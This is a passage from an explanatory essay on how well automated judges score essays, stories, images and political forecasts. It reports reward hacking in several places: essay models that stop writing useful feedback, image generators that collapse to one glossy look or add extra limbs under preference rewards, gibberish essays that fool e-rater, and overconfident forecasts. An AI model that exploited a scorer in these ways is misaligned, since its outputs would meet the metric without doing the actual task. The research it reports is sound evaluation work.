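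The comparison is approximate, because Uto averaged the two marks for five of the questions, whereas the official score uses the higher or lower one. Still, several fitted systems mark about as reliably as one person. The systems' scores have barely changed in years. BERT with hand-chosen features had already reached 0.801 when Ormerod and colleagues wrote in 2021, and *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) suggests researchers may have got all they can from the ASAP set.

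RLAES's training method is more interesting than its score. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It writes feedback on an essay and then gives a mark, and reinforcement learning rewards both. The mark loses points in proportion to its distance from the official score, so on a six-point scale a mark that is off by one loses 2 points. The feedback earns up to 1 point, depending on how many items an AI judge ticks on a checklist of yes-or-no questions, including whether the feedback covers what matters and is faithful to the essay.

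Training would have taken an estimated 959 hours if the judge had checked every step. Jin and colleagues instead had it check every thirtieth step and stay on only while the feedback was below a set standard. The judge was active in 290 of 6,075 steps, and training took 156 hours.

Jin and colleagues also trained a version with no reward for feedback. Its kappa was 0.802, almost the same as with the reward, but its feedback got much worse. On the first ASAP question, the checklist score rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and then fell to 0.43, while kappa rose from 0.05 to above 0.83. Two engineers divided the pairs between them and preferred the original, untrained model's feedback to this version's in 89% of comparisons. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model at first used its feedback to work out the mark, then learned to predict the mark without it.

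An automated scorer can match human markers' grades as closely as another human would, yet be unable to explain well why an essay deserves its grade. This should make us suspicious of what it has learned.

### Nonsense, length and rare words

Page, who designed Project Essay Grade, acknowledged that his program did not measure what teachers cared about. Computers of the time could not tell whether a student had chosen the right word, but they could count the words missing from a list of common ones, and students with better diction tend to use rarer words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) argues that automatic scoring had not really moved beyond such indirect measures half a century later. He compares them to a full library in someone's house, which suggests that the owner is well read, though an interior decorator may have bought the books.

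In 2014, Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with three undergraduates to build a program that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long words. They built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. One of its essays contains the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a paid practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to graduate study. The site used e-rater, the scoring engine of the testing company ETS. Every essay got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the full 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

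EASE, the scorer in the table above, also gave the program's essays high marks. On three of the eight ASAP questions, EASE agrees with the official score better than the two human markers agree with each other. But the ASAP essays included no gibberish written with long words, so EASE could score them well without being able to distinguish an argument from gibberish.

Researchers at ETS replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that e-rater could flag these essays without harming honest ones, though they acknowledged that this was only one way to game a scorer. Perelman was unimpressed, because the new version still gave a 5 to about three quarters of 20,000 nonsense essays on one task, even though it flagged them, and because no student could run Babel in an exam room. Students can still memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, which no detector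 of complete nonsense will catch.

A current language model follows an argument far better than e-rater did, and probably would not be fooled by the amygdala sentence. The worry about stand-ins remains, though, because any scorer fitted to marks learns whatever predicts them. Length, vocabulary and sound argument tend to go together in ordinary essays, but a student trying to raise the mark can supply length and vocabulary without a sound argument, and so can a language model in training.

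Rangel and Davalos tested how well length alone predicts an essay's mark. They first gave 18 open-weight language models 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection with marks from 1 to 6, along with the official rubric but no examples. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached a kappa of 0.604, and the median was 0.48, compared with 0.745 for two human markers. They then built a scorer that used only an essay's word count, and set the boundaries between marks using 100 marked essays. It reached 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models.

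The human marks correlated with essay length at 0.73, and the typical model's marks at only 0.42. It isn't obvious which marks are more accurate. A 14-year-old who writes 500 words has often developed the argument further than one who writes 200, but human markers may also reward length itself. Rangel and Davalos think the models' marks may be closer to what the rubric describes.

A scorer that combined length with the average mark of the three best models reached 0.758, slightly above the human figure. This is a cheap and effective method for a school that wants marks like its teachers'. But students could raise their marks by padding their writing, and Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions that matter.

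Some newer models may not need the help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 on the first 50 of these essays when given only the rubric. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

A program can also agree with human markers overall and still mark particular groups unfairly. Perelman cites research by ETS's own staff on the 2012 version of e-rater. On one of the two essays in the graduate test, it marked test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did. It marked African American test-takers lower than humans did. The researchers thought coaching might explain part of the higher marks for Chinese test-takers, since some Chinese schools taught students to memorise long passages, which human markers recognised as off-topic. Perelman also notes that e-rater missed about half of wrong or missing articles,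 a common mistake among Mandarin speakers, but was good at spotting non-standard verb forms, which occur in some African American varieties of English.

These gaps were found in one old program, and a language model may have different ones or none. But any scorer that detects some faults more reliably than others will be harsher on students who tend to make the faults it detects best, and an average kappa over all students won't reveal this.

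### Stories and votes

Fiction has no equivalent of two trained markers with an official rubric, so researchers have looked for other records of what readers prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in answer to a prompt and others vote for the ones they like.

Raw vote counts are a poor guide to a story's quality, so Fein and colleagues cleaned the data first. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, under 50 words or over about 1,500 words. They then paired stories written for the same prompt, and kept a pair only if the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the winner had been posted later. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so a later story that wins probably does so for some reason other than timing. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer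 and shorter stories won equally often.

This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The cleaning helped. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on about a million pairs with no correction for length, levelled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

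| Judge in LitBench | Matches the vote (%) |
|---|---|
| Small open models, used as they come | 58–60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best unfitted judge | 73 |
| Reward model that gives each story a score | 78 |
| Model trained to name the winner | 78 |
| The same, trained to give reasons first | 72 |

Specialised training allowed a model with eight billion parameters to beat much larger ones. The off-the-shelf judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Fein and colleagues do not report how often one human reader would match the votes, so we cannot say how far a model could improve on 78%.

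Fein and colleagues also tested the best reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and 46 paid readers in the United States and Britain compared its highest-ranked story with its lowest-ranked. The readers preferred the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model generalises, but the result is weak because the best and worst of 64 stories should be much easier to tell apart than two picked at random.

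The readers may be partly to blame, since general readers barely agreed with one another in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Stories by a single model may also be too alike to rank reliably, or the reward model may have learned to judge only Reddit stories.

The votes partly reflect the forum's taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. In one pair, the prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. The winner describes a singer who bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. In the losing story, Satan smears God's blood over the walls of an asylum. Losers often seemed dry or confusing, but bad grammar wasn't usually the reason they lost.

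A statistical analysis gave similar results. Stories with introspection, dark wit or warm families tended to win, while stories with long passages of world-building or a first-person narrator throughout tended to lose. A simple model using only such features predicted 61% of the votes. Some of these preferences are defensible as literary judgements, but others would count against a lot of admired fiction, such as the many great novels told entirely in the first person.

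Votes also depend on things outside the text, and Fein and colleagues mention humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. In some of their candidate instructions, the AI judges were told to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit rather than decide which was better. That describes what LitBench measures more accurately.

### Does it help a judge to explain itself?

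The trained judge in LitBench became less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, falling from 78% to 72%, although doing so usually helps models in mathematics. Fein and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to a judgement about narrative. Another reason may be that the model learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which picked the winner only 70% of the time.

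*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) got the opposite result with a different method. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better story passage in each of more than 4,000 pairs, without saying why. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each pair in both orders and gave reasons for its choices. The researchers kept its reasons only for the roughly 1,400 pairs where it agreed with the screenwriter both times. Tossing a coin for each order would have produced agreement both times on about 1,000 pairs, so Gemini was not a very good judge either.

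They first trained their reward model to imitate these explanations. They then used reinforcement learning on the screenwriters' remaining pairs and on other pairs where several AI models agreed, rewarding the model for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasons it gave. On 500 new pairs, it agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after imitation alone. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with them 62% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%.

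A reward model of the same size that gave only a score reached 54.1%. Li and colleagues credit the written reasoning for the difference, but the training data may matter more. Fein and colleagues' score-only model did very well on its own task after training on about ten times as many human preferences as the screenwriters supplied. LitBench controlled the comparison better by training the same kind of model to give verdicts with and without reasons.

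A difference between the two tasks could also explain the conflict. Li and colleagues' passages had to continue a given plot, follow an outline and keep the characters consistent, while the Reddit stories only had to please readers. A judge can check some of Li and colleagues' requirements one by one, so a written checklist should help. Jin and colleagues found something similar when they tested judges of feedback on essays. GPT-5.5 matched the human preference in 79% of 136 pairs when it just chose between two pieces of feedback, and in 92% when it went through a checklist for each.

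Reasoning can also correct a known bias. When Jin and colleagues asked Qwen3.7-Max to explain why ASAP essays did not deserve one mark less, its kappa rose from 0.446 to 0.506, mainly because the explanations offset its tendency to mark too harshly.

### Excellent work and unfamiliar work

A fitted scorer can reasonably replace one of two human markers on ordinary essays that answer a familiar question. According to *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024), the organisers of the ASAP competition similarly thought machine scoring suitable for low-stakes tests, or as a second reader in high-stakes ones.

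Excellent essays are harder for models to grade. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, 97% of the marks from the open-weight models were 2, 3 or 4. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that people had marked 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had marked 1. The typical model gave the matching mark to only 3% of the 72 essays that people had marked 5 or 6. Fitting helped a good deal, since the scorer that combined three models with essay length gave 71% of those essays a 5 or a 6. But part of that gain came from length, so a short, brilliant essay would still be at a disadvantage. The sample also contained only ten essays marked 6, which gives a scorer very few examples of the best work to learn from.

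Squeezed marks harm best-of-N only if they affect the order of the drafts. A judge that gives whole marks and rarely leaves the range from 2 to 4 will produce many ties, often among the strongest drafts, where the choice matters most. Pairwise comparison avoids the ties, but LitBench gives little reason to trust it with the best fiction. Its stories come from an internet forum, and the cleaning removed pairs of similar popularity. A judge trained on them can learn which amateur stories are more popular, but the data has no examples of the difference between good and great published stories.

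A grader's accuracy on unfamiliar work depends on how much that work differs from what it was trained on. When Rangel and Davalos fitted their combined scorer on six essay questions and tested it on a seventh, kappa averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. The scorer did worst on a question about car-free cities, which drew the longest essays, because length and marks were related differently there. Jin and colleagues tested RLAES only on the questions it was trained on.

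University work is harder for machines to grade. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports kappas between −0.04 and 0.02 for unfitted models on student essays in higher education, which is no better than chance. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement depended on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a university has to compare the machine with its own markers first rather than rely on another university's results. Those markers also have to agree with each other. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), GPT-4o and a Llama model mostly matched people less well on work that people had disagreed about.

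Models that judge stories generalize worst to other writing. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five public benchmarks of writing quality, made up largely of AI-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, which is about chance. A developer who used this reward model to train a writing model would be relying on it to judge AI-written drafts.

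## How well do machines judge art?

Automatic judges have influenced AI-generated images more than AI-written stories. Developers have used them to choose a generator's training images, and later to train the generator directly on the judges' scores.

### Predicting a rating

An aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate a picture. The best-known one comes from LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) describes training it on people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image.

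CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, first turns the picture into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose the vector had only three numbers, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. With weights of 4, −2 and 3 and a constant of 4, the score would be 4 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 6.1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come as close as possible to people's ratings.

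The weights are the same for every picture. If part of the vector tracks bright colour and has a positive weight, brightness raises the score of a funeral scene as much as it raises the score of a beach scene. Schuhmann also tried more flexible models, and some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the simple one because he preferred the look of the pictures it ranked highest.

He then scored 2.37 billion web images with English captions. About 600 million got 5 or more, and 625,000 got 6.5 or more. The developers of Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, trained its first version on the images that scored at least 5. Developers now disclose less about their training images, so nobody outside the companies knows how common this filtering still is.

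The predictor has also served as a reward. In an experiment in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), a model rewrites a user's prompt and gets a larger reward if the new prompt produces a prettier picture. Each extra point from the predictor multiplies the reward by about 2.7, but the reward is zero if the picture strays too far from the original prompt.

### Choosing between two pictures

Preference models learn from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. This avoids a problem with ratings, where people may score any sunset above any car park because they prefer the subject. A preference model also takes the prompt as input, so it can give an attractive picture a lower score for showing the wrong thing. As with essays, developers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

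Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, tested several of these models on how often they picked the image that people had preferred.

| Model | Human choices in its dataset | Accuracy on its own test set (%) | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | none (ratings only) | – | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
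| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 76.9 | 76.9 |

The last column favors HPSv3 because it includes images from newer generators and real photographs, which the older models had not trained on. But HPSv3 also beat PickScore and HPSv2 on their own test sets. Much of the improvement came from replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that also takes images as input. With the same training data, a version built on CLIP reached only 63.5%.

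HPSv3 predicts an average score and a spread for each picture. If one picture's average is 2 points higher than another's, the usual formula gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. If both scores have a spread of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. Training therefore penalizes the model less for a wrong prediction when the spreads are large.

Ma and colleagues measured agreement between annotators at 59.9% on HPSv2's dataset and 76.5% on HPSv3's. Twenty professional artists, whose verdicts served as an entrance test for HPSv3's annotators, reached 80%. HPSv3 therefore seems to be about as good as a person, but its task was easier because nine to nineteen people judged most pairs, and a pooled verdict is easier to match than one person's. Pooling probably also explains how HPSv2 could score 83.3% on pictures that people disagreed about so often.

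*HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a successor to HPSv3. To compare the two models, researchers trained two copies of the generator Qwen-Image in the same way, one on each model's scores. Twelve people compared the resulting pictures for 100 prompts and preferred the one from the copy trained on the new model's scores 77.5% of the time.

### Vision-language models as judges

A developer can also show two pictures to a general-purpose vision-language model and ask which is better. On a benchmark of human preferences about text and images, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 70–76% of the time and the best open models about 64%, according to *MJ1* (2026). The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% on the part of that benchmark that covers generated pictures, according to *RubricRM* (2026).

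These judges do much better when they see both pictures together. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash picked people's favourite in 70.8% of pairs this way. When it scored each picture separately, the figure fell to 36.6%, probably because it gave both pictures in many pairs the same score.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PixelBench*, avoided most ties by asking for marks out of 100. They also compared the judge with people who knew about art. Twelve AI systems each completed 100 tasks in pixel art, the blocky style of early video games, and ten raters with professional art backgrounds ranked the twelve versions of each piece. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then marked every picture on its own. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is

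τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 0 means two rankings agree on half of the pairs, and a tau of 1 means they agree on all of them. Hong, Yao and colleagues compared each of ten raters with the average of the other nine, and the raters scored between 0.465 and 0.649. Astra scored 0.554, so it put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the raters did, and it beat three of the ten. Claude Opus 5 beat one, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat none.

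Detailed instructions made little difference. Astra reached 0.528 when asked only for an overall score, and 0.557 against all ten raters with a rubric, a reference picture and a change to the image's margins. Astra had drawn many of the best pictures itself, so it might have favoured its own work, but nine of the ten raters also ranked it first.

This is good evidence that a current model can judge craft about as well as a trained person. It is weaker evidence that a model can judge art in a wider sense, because the raters judged visual quality and how well each picture followed its instructions.

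### Whose taste?

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, nearly all of them paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

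Part of this gap may come from the medium rather than the culture, since the predictor tends to score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. European paintings had a median score of 5.73, while European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. A filter that kept only images scoring 5 or more would still keep most of the European paintings and remove most of the African, Oceanian and ancient American works.

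The preference for realism is clearer, because Taylor and colleagues also tested 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, most of them by modern Western artists. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Salvador Dalí's or Andy Warhol's. In LAION's own collection, images were more likely than average to reach 6.5 if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

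The ratings came from a narrow group of people. About 60% of the predictor's training images were photographs from an English-language competition site, rated by its users between 2002 and 2012. Most of the others were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, 50 of whom gave 87% of those ratings. The predictor may also have influenced HPSv3. To find good photographs for their dataset, Ma and colleagues kept the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic predictor, apparently LAION's.

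Preference models have their own biases, especially about faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though two of the four were real photographs. People tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one, even when asked only about image quality. Asking about aesthetic preference made the effect stronger.

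Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 photographs, changing one facial attribute at a time. Of 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a similar model called MPS (between 0.49 and 0.68). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, perhaps because its annotators' instructions stressed fidelity and matching the prompt. The LAION predictor, which did not learn from such choices, showed no clear pattern of this kind.

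General-purpose models have this problem too. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared the aesthetic judgements of 19 multimodal models with those of different groups of people. Given no information about the user, 17 of the models were closer to women's preferences than to men's. When rating pictures, nearly all of them came closest to university-educated women aged 22 to 25.

### Training a generator on the score

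A biased score does more damage when a generator trains on it. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a generator called FLUX to raise its HPSv2.1 score. They trained another copy with their own correction.

| Measure, from Chen and colleagues | Before training | Trained on the score | Trained with the correction |
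|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Accuracy on objects, counts and positions | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Variety of brightness, contrast and saturation | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

Chen and colleagues measured style coverage by matching each generated picture with the painting closest to it in style. They then estimated how many different paintings the generator could match and divided that number by the figure for real art. FLUX had about 18% of the variety of real paintings before training and about 4% afterwards. Prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces, and requests for dim or black-and-white pictures produced the same glossy look.

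People noticed the loss. Twenty evaluators compared sets of pictures from five models and chose the model that best showed the variety the prompts asked for. On lighting and colour, the original FLUX got 26.7% of the votes and the copy trained on the score got 7.7%. On style, the figures were 18.2% and 8.6%.

The correction relies on the fact that HPSv2.1 gives a glossy picture a lower score when the word "realistic" is added to the prompt. Chen and colleagues replaced the word with a learned shift in the prompt's vector and scored every picture against the shifted prompt. When 20 people chose the best of five pictures for each of 100 ordinary prompts, the corrected model got 48.2% of the votes. But it trained for only 20 steps, while the copy that collapsed trained for 300. Another method that ran for 20 steps also kept its pictures varied, although its HPSv2.1 score fell slightly, so shorter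 training may account for some of the benefit.

Image models other than FLUX, trained on scores other than HPS, also lose variety. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, but *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore with such a penalty still produced pictures for a single prompt that were only about half as varied as the original model's. *ReNFT* (2026) proposes a way to repair models that have already lost variety, and reports that it restores variety while maintaining the reward.

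Ordinary preference tests can easily miss this problem. In the comparison of HPSv3 with its successor, people saw one picture from each model per prompt, and someone who sees a single attractive portrait can't tell that the model gives everyone the same face.

Training on a score can also make individual pictures worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator on several rewards. With each reward, it produced distorted objects, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards had not prevented these faults, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean image and one faulty one. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance, and an aesthetic predictor did so in only 84.

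They then prompted a vision-language model to judge whether a picture contains anything unrealistic, and refined the prompt's wording automatically on about 200 examples. This judge preferred the clean image in 161 pairs. Adding it to the HPS reward raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

### Prompt, appeal and merit

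A picture can match its prompt without being popular, or be popular without having much artistic merit, and a single score doesn't show these differences.

Whether a picture matches its prompt is the easiest of these to judge, because a developer can break the prompt into yes-or-no questions. If the prompt asks for two tennis rackets on a white table, a model can check whether there are two rackets and whether the table is white. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer as a human annotator on 93% of 1,810 such questions. *KnowVis* (2026) reports 94.5% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different set (κ = 0.82). Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict on whether the whole picture passed matched the human verdict only 88% of the time, because one wrong answer can change the result.

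Preference models estimate broad appeal, and can favour it over what the prompt asked for. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote prompts that asked for ugly, gloomy or badly lit pictures. One asked for a noisy image with poor lighting and no background detail. HPSv3, a preference model, gave 0.17 to a picture that followed these instructions and 11.56 to a conventionally attractive one that ignored them. Mannering and colleagues found that generators trained on preferences could produce attractive faces when the prompt asked for unattractive ones.

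Guo and colleagues object to using one average taste for everyone. They don't think the models have failed technically, since the models do what their developers trained them to do. HPSv3's training data makes the problem worse, because Ma and colleagues kept only annotated pairs with more than 95% confidence in the preferred picture, which leaves out pictures people disagree about.

Neither kind of score measures artistic merit. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, about the average for pictures by Stable Diffusion 3, one of the weakest generators that Ma and colleagues tested. Attractive AI-generated pictures often score between 10 and 15. It would be a mistake to train a generator away from pictures like Munch's just because most people might well prefer one of these on their wall.

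### What the image alone can't show

Some of a picture's merit depends on facts outside it. A new, exact copy of *The Scream* has the same pixels as the original, so any judge that sees only the pixels must give both the same score. Such a judge also can't tell whether a picture was the first of its kind or imitates thousands of others. To judge originality, a model needs information about when the picture was made and what came before it.

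A developer could give a vision-language model a painting's date, its title and the artist's earlier work. The model may also recognise a famous painting, but then it might only be repeating the painting's reputation. A fairer test would use unfamiliar works, with and without their history, and compare the model's judgements with those of art historians.

A program could also measure how much a new picture differs from every earlier one, much as Chen and colleagues searched for the nearest painting in style. This would detect novelty, but random coloured dots would be novel too, so someone would still have to judge whether the new picture was worth making.

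Context matters even for ordinary photographs. Most of the LAION predictor's training images came from a competition site where users voted on how good a photograph was for a set theme. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor learned from the marks without the themes, so it may have learned to mark down frightening pictures, even those meant to frighten.

As Taylor and colleagues note, the researchers who first collected the site's votes found that the photographs people disagreed about most were often unconventional, for example because they used a technique in a new way. LAION trained its predictor only on each photograph's average mark, which hides this disagreement and so removes a clue to originality.

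## Which parts of a political analysis can be checked?

A picture makes few statements that a judge could look up, but a political analysis is full of them. Take this short one, about an invented country:

> The Liberals left the government on Monday, four days after the cabinet rejected their pension plan. They left because a poll had put them at 6%, close to the 5% a party needs to enter parliament, and they wanted a quarrel that voters would notice. There is an 80% chance of an election before the end of June. The party behaved irresponsibly by leaving while hospitals were waiting for a new budget.

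| Part | Example | What a check consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | The dates, the cabinet's decision, the 6% poll | Looking them up |
| Causal explanation | The party left because of the poll | Testing what else would be true if the explanation were right |
| Forecast | An 80% chance of an election by the end of June | Waiting until July, then scoring the probability |
| Value judgement | The party behaved irresponsibly | Checking the facts behind it, and whether the writer holds other parties to the same standard |
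| Balance | What the whole text includes, omits and stresses | Comparing it with the writer's treatment of the other side |

An AI judge with a search tool could confirm the factual claims in seconds. It should also look for facts the writer omitted. If three other polls that week put the Liberals at 9%, the sentence about 6% is accurate but misleading.

The claim that the Liberals left because of a poor poll implies that they would have stayed if their polling had been better. Nobody can rerun the week to check that, but a judge can test other implications. If the poll caused the decision, the party's leaders probably discussed leaving before the cabinet voted on pensions, and they will probably turn down a better pension offer now. Evidence on either point makes the explanation more or less likely but doesn't prove or disprove it.

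The word "irresponsibly" is based partly on the fact that hospitals need the budget and partly on a view about how much a party may risk to save itself. That view can't be checked against any record.

### Scoring a forecast

The forecast comes closest to a checkable task. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the usual score for forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the country holds an election by the end of June and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

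This score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q, then

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q. An analyst who believes the chance is 80% therefore expects to score 0.16 by forecasting 80%, 0.20 by forecasting 100%, and 0.25 by forecasting 50%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

The second term depends on the question, not the analyst. If 10% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 10% every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about any of them. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions.

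A single forecast also proves little. If the election doesn't take place, the analyst may just have been unlucky, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Over many forecasts, about 80% of the events an analyst rates at 80% should happen. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied this kind of scoring to political experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts barely beat chance and were less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and those most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident. A bold thesis and a confident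 tone also make an essay persuasive, so a judge that rewards persuasiveness may favor the habits that made these experts inaccurate.

### AI against professional forecasters

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The AI team had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

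The near-tie applies only to the best systems, since a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

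The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. But some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and a forecaster can do well by copying that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. A bot and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating it. On these questions, parity may mean only that AI models and superforecasters both stay close to the market price.

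### Training on what happened

Once it is known whether an event happened, a developer can use the outcome to score forecasts of it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, rewarded a small model with the negative of its Brier score. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with news headlines from before each forecast date, and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

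The group formula that DeepSeek used for R1 led to overconfident forecasts here, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0.85 and 0.95, which are equally good because each is off by 0.05. The 0.95 forecast scores 0.02 better when the event happens and 0.18 worse when it doesn't. The event happens nine times as often as not, so the gains and losses cancel. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so training pushes the model towards 0.95 nine times for every time it pushes it towards 0.85.

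With the division, 39% of the forecasts in one of Turtel and colleagues' runs were below 10% or above 90%. The model gave a zero probability that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model is not really searching and reasoning. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that training on the Brier score damages calibration in practice, although the score is sound in principle.

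Later projects dropped the division. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. In *AlphaBet* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues had a model search the news for itself and forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, so they could score several forecasts against one outcome.

| Project | Measure | Before training | After training | For comparison |
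|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 for market prices |
| Mantic | Metaculus score out of 100 (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 for answering 18.8% every time |
| Ye and colleagues | Brier score summed over all outcomes (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 for giving every outcome the same chance |

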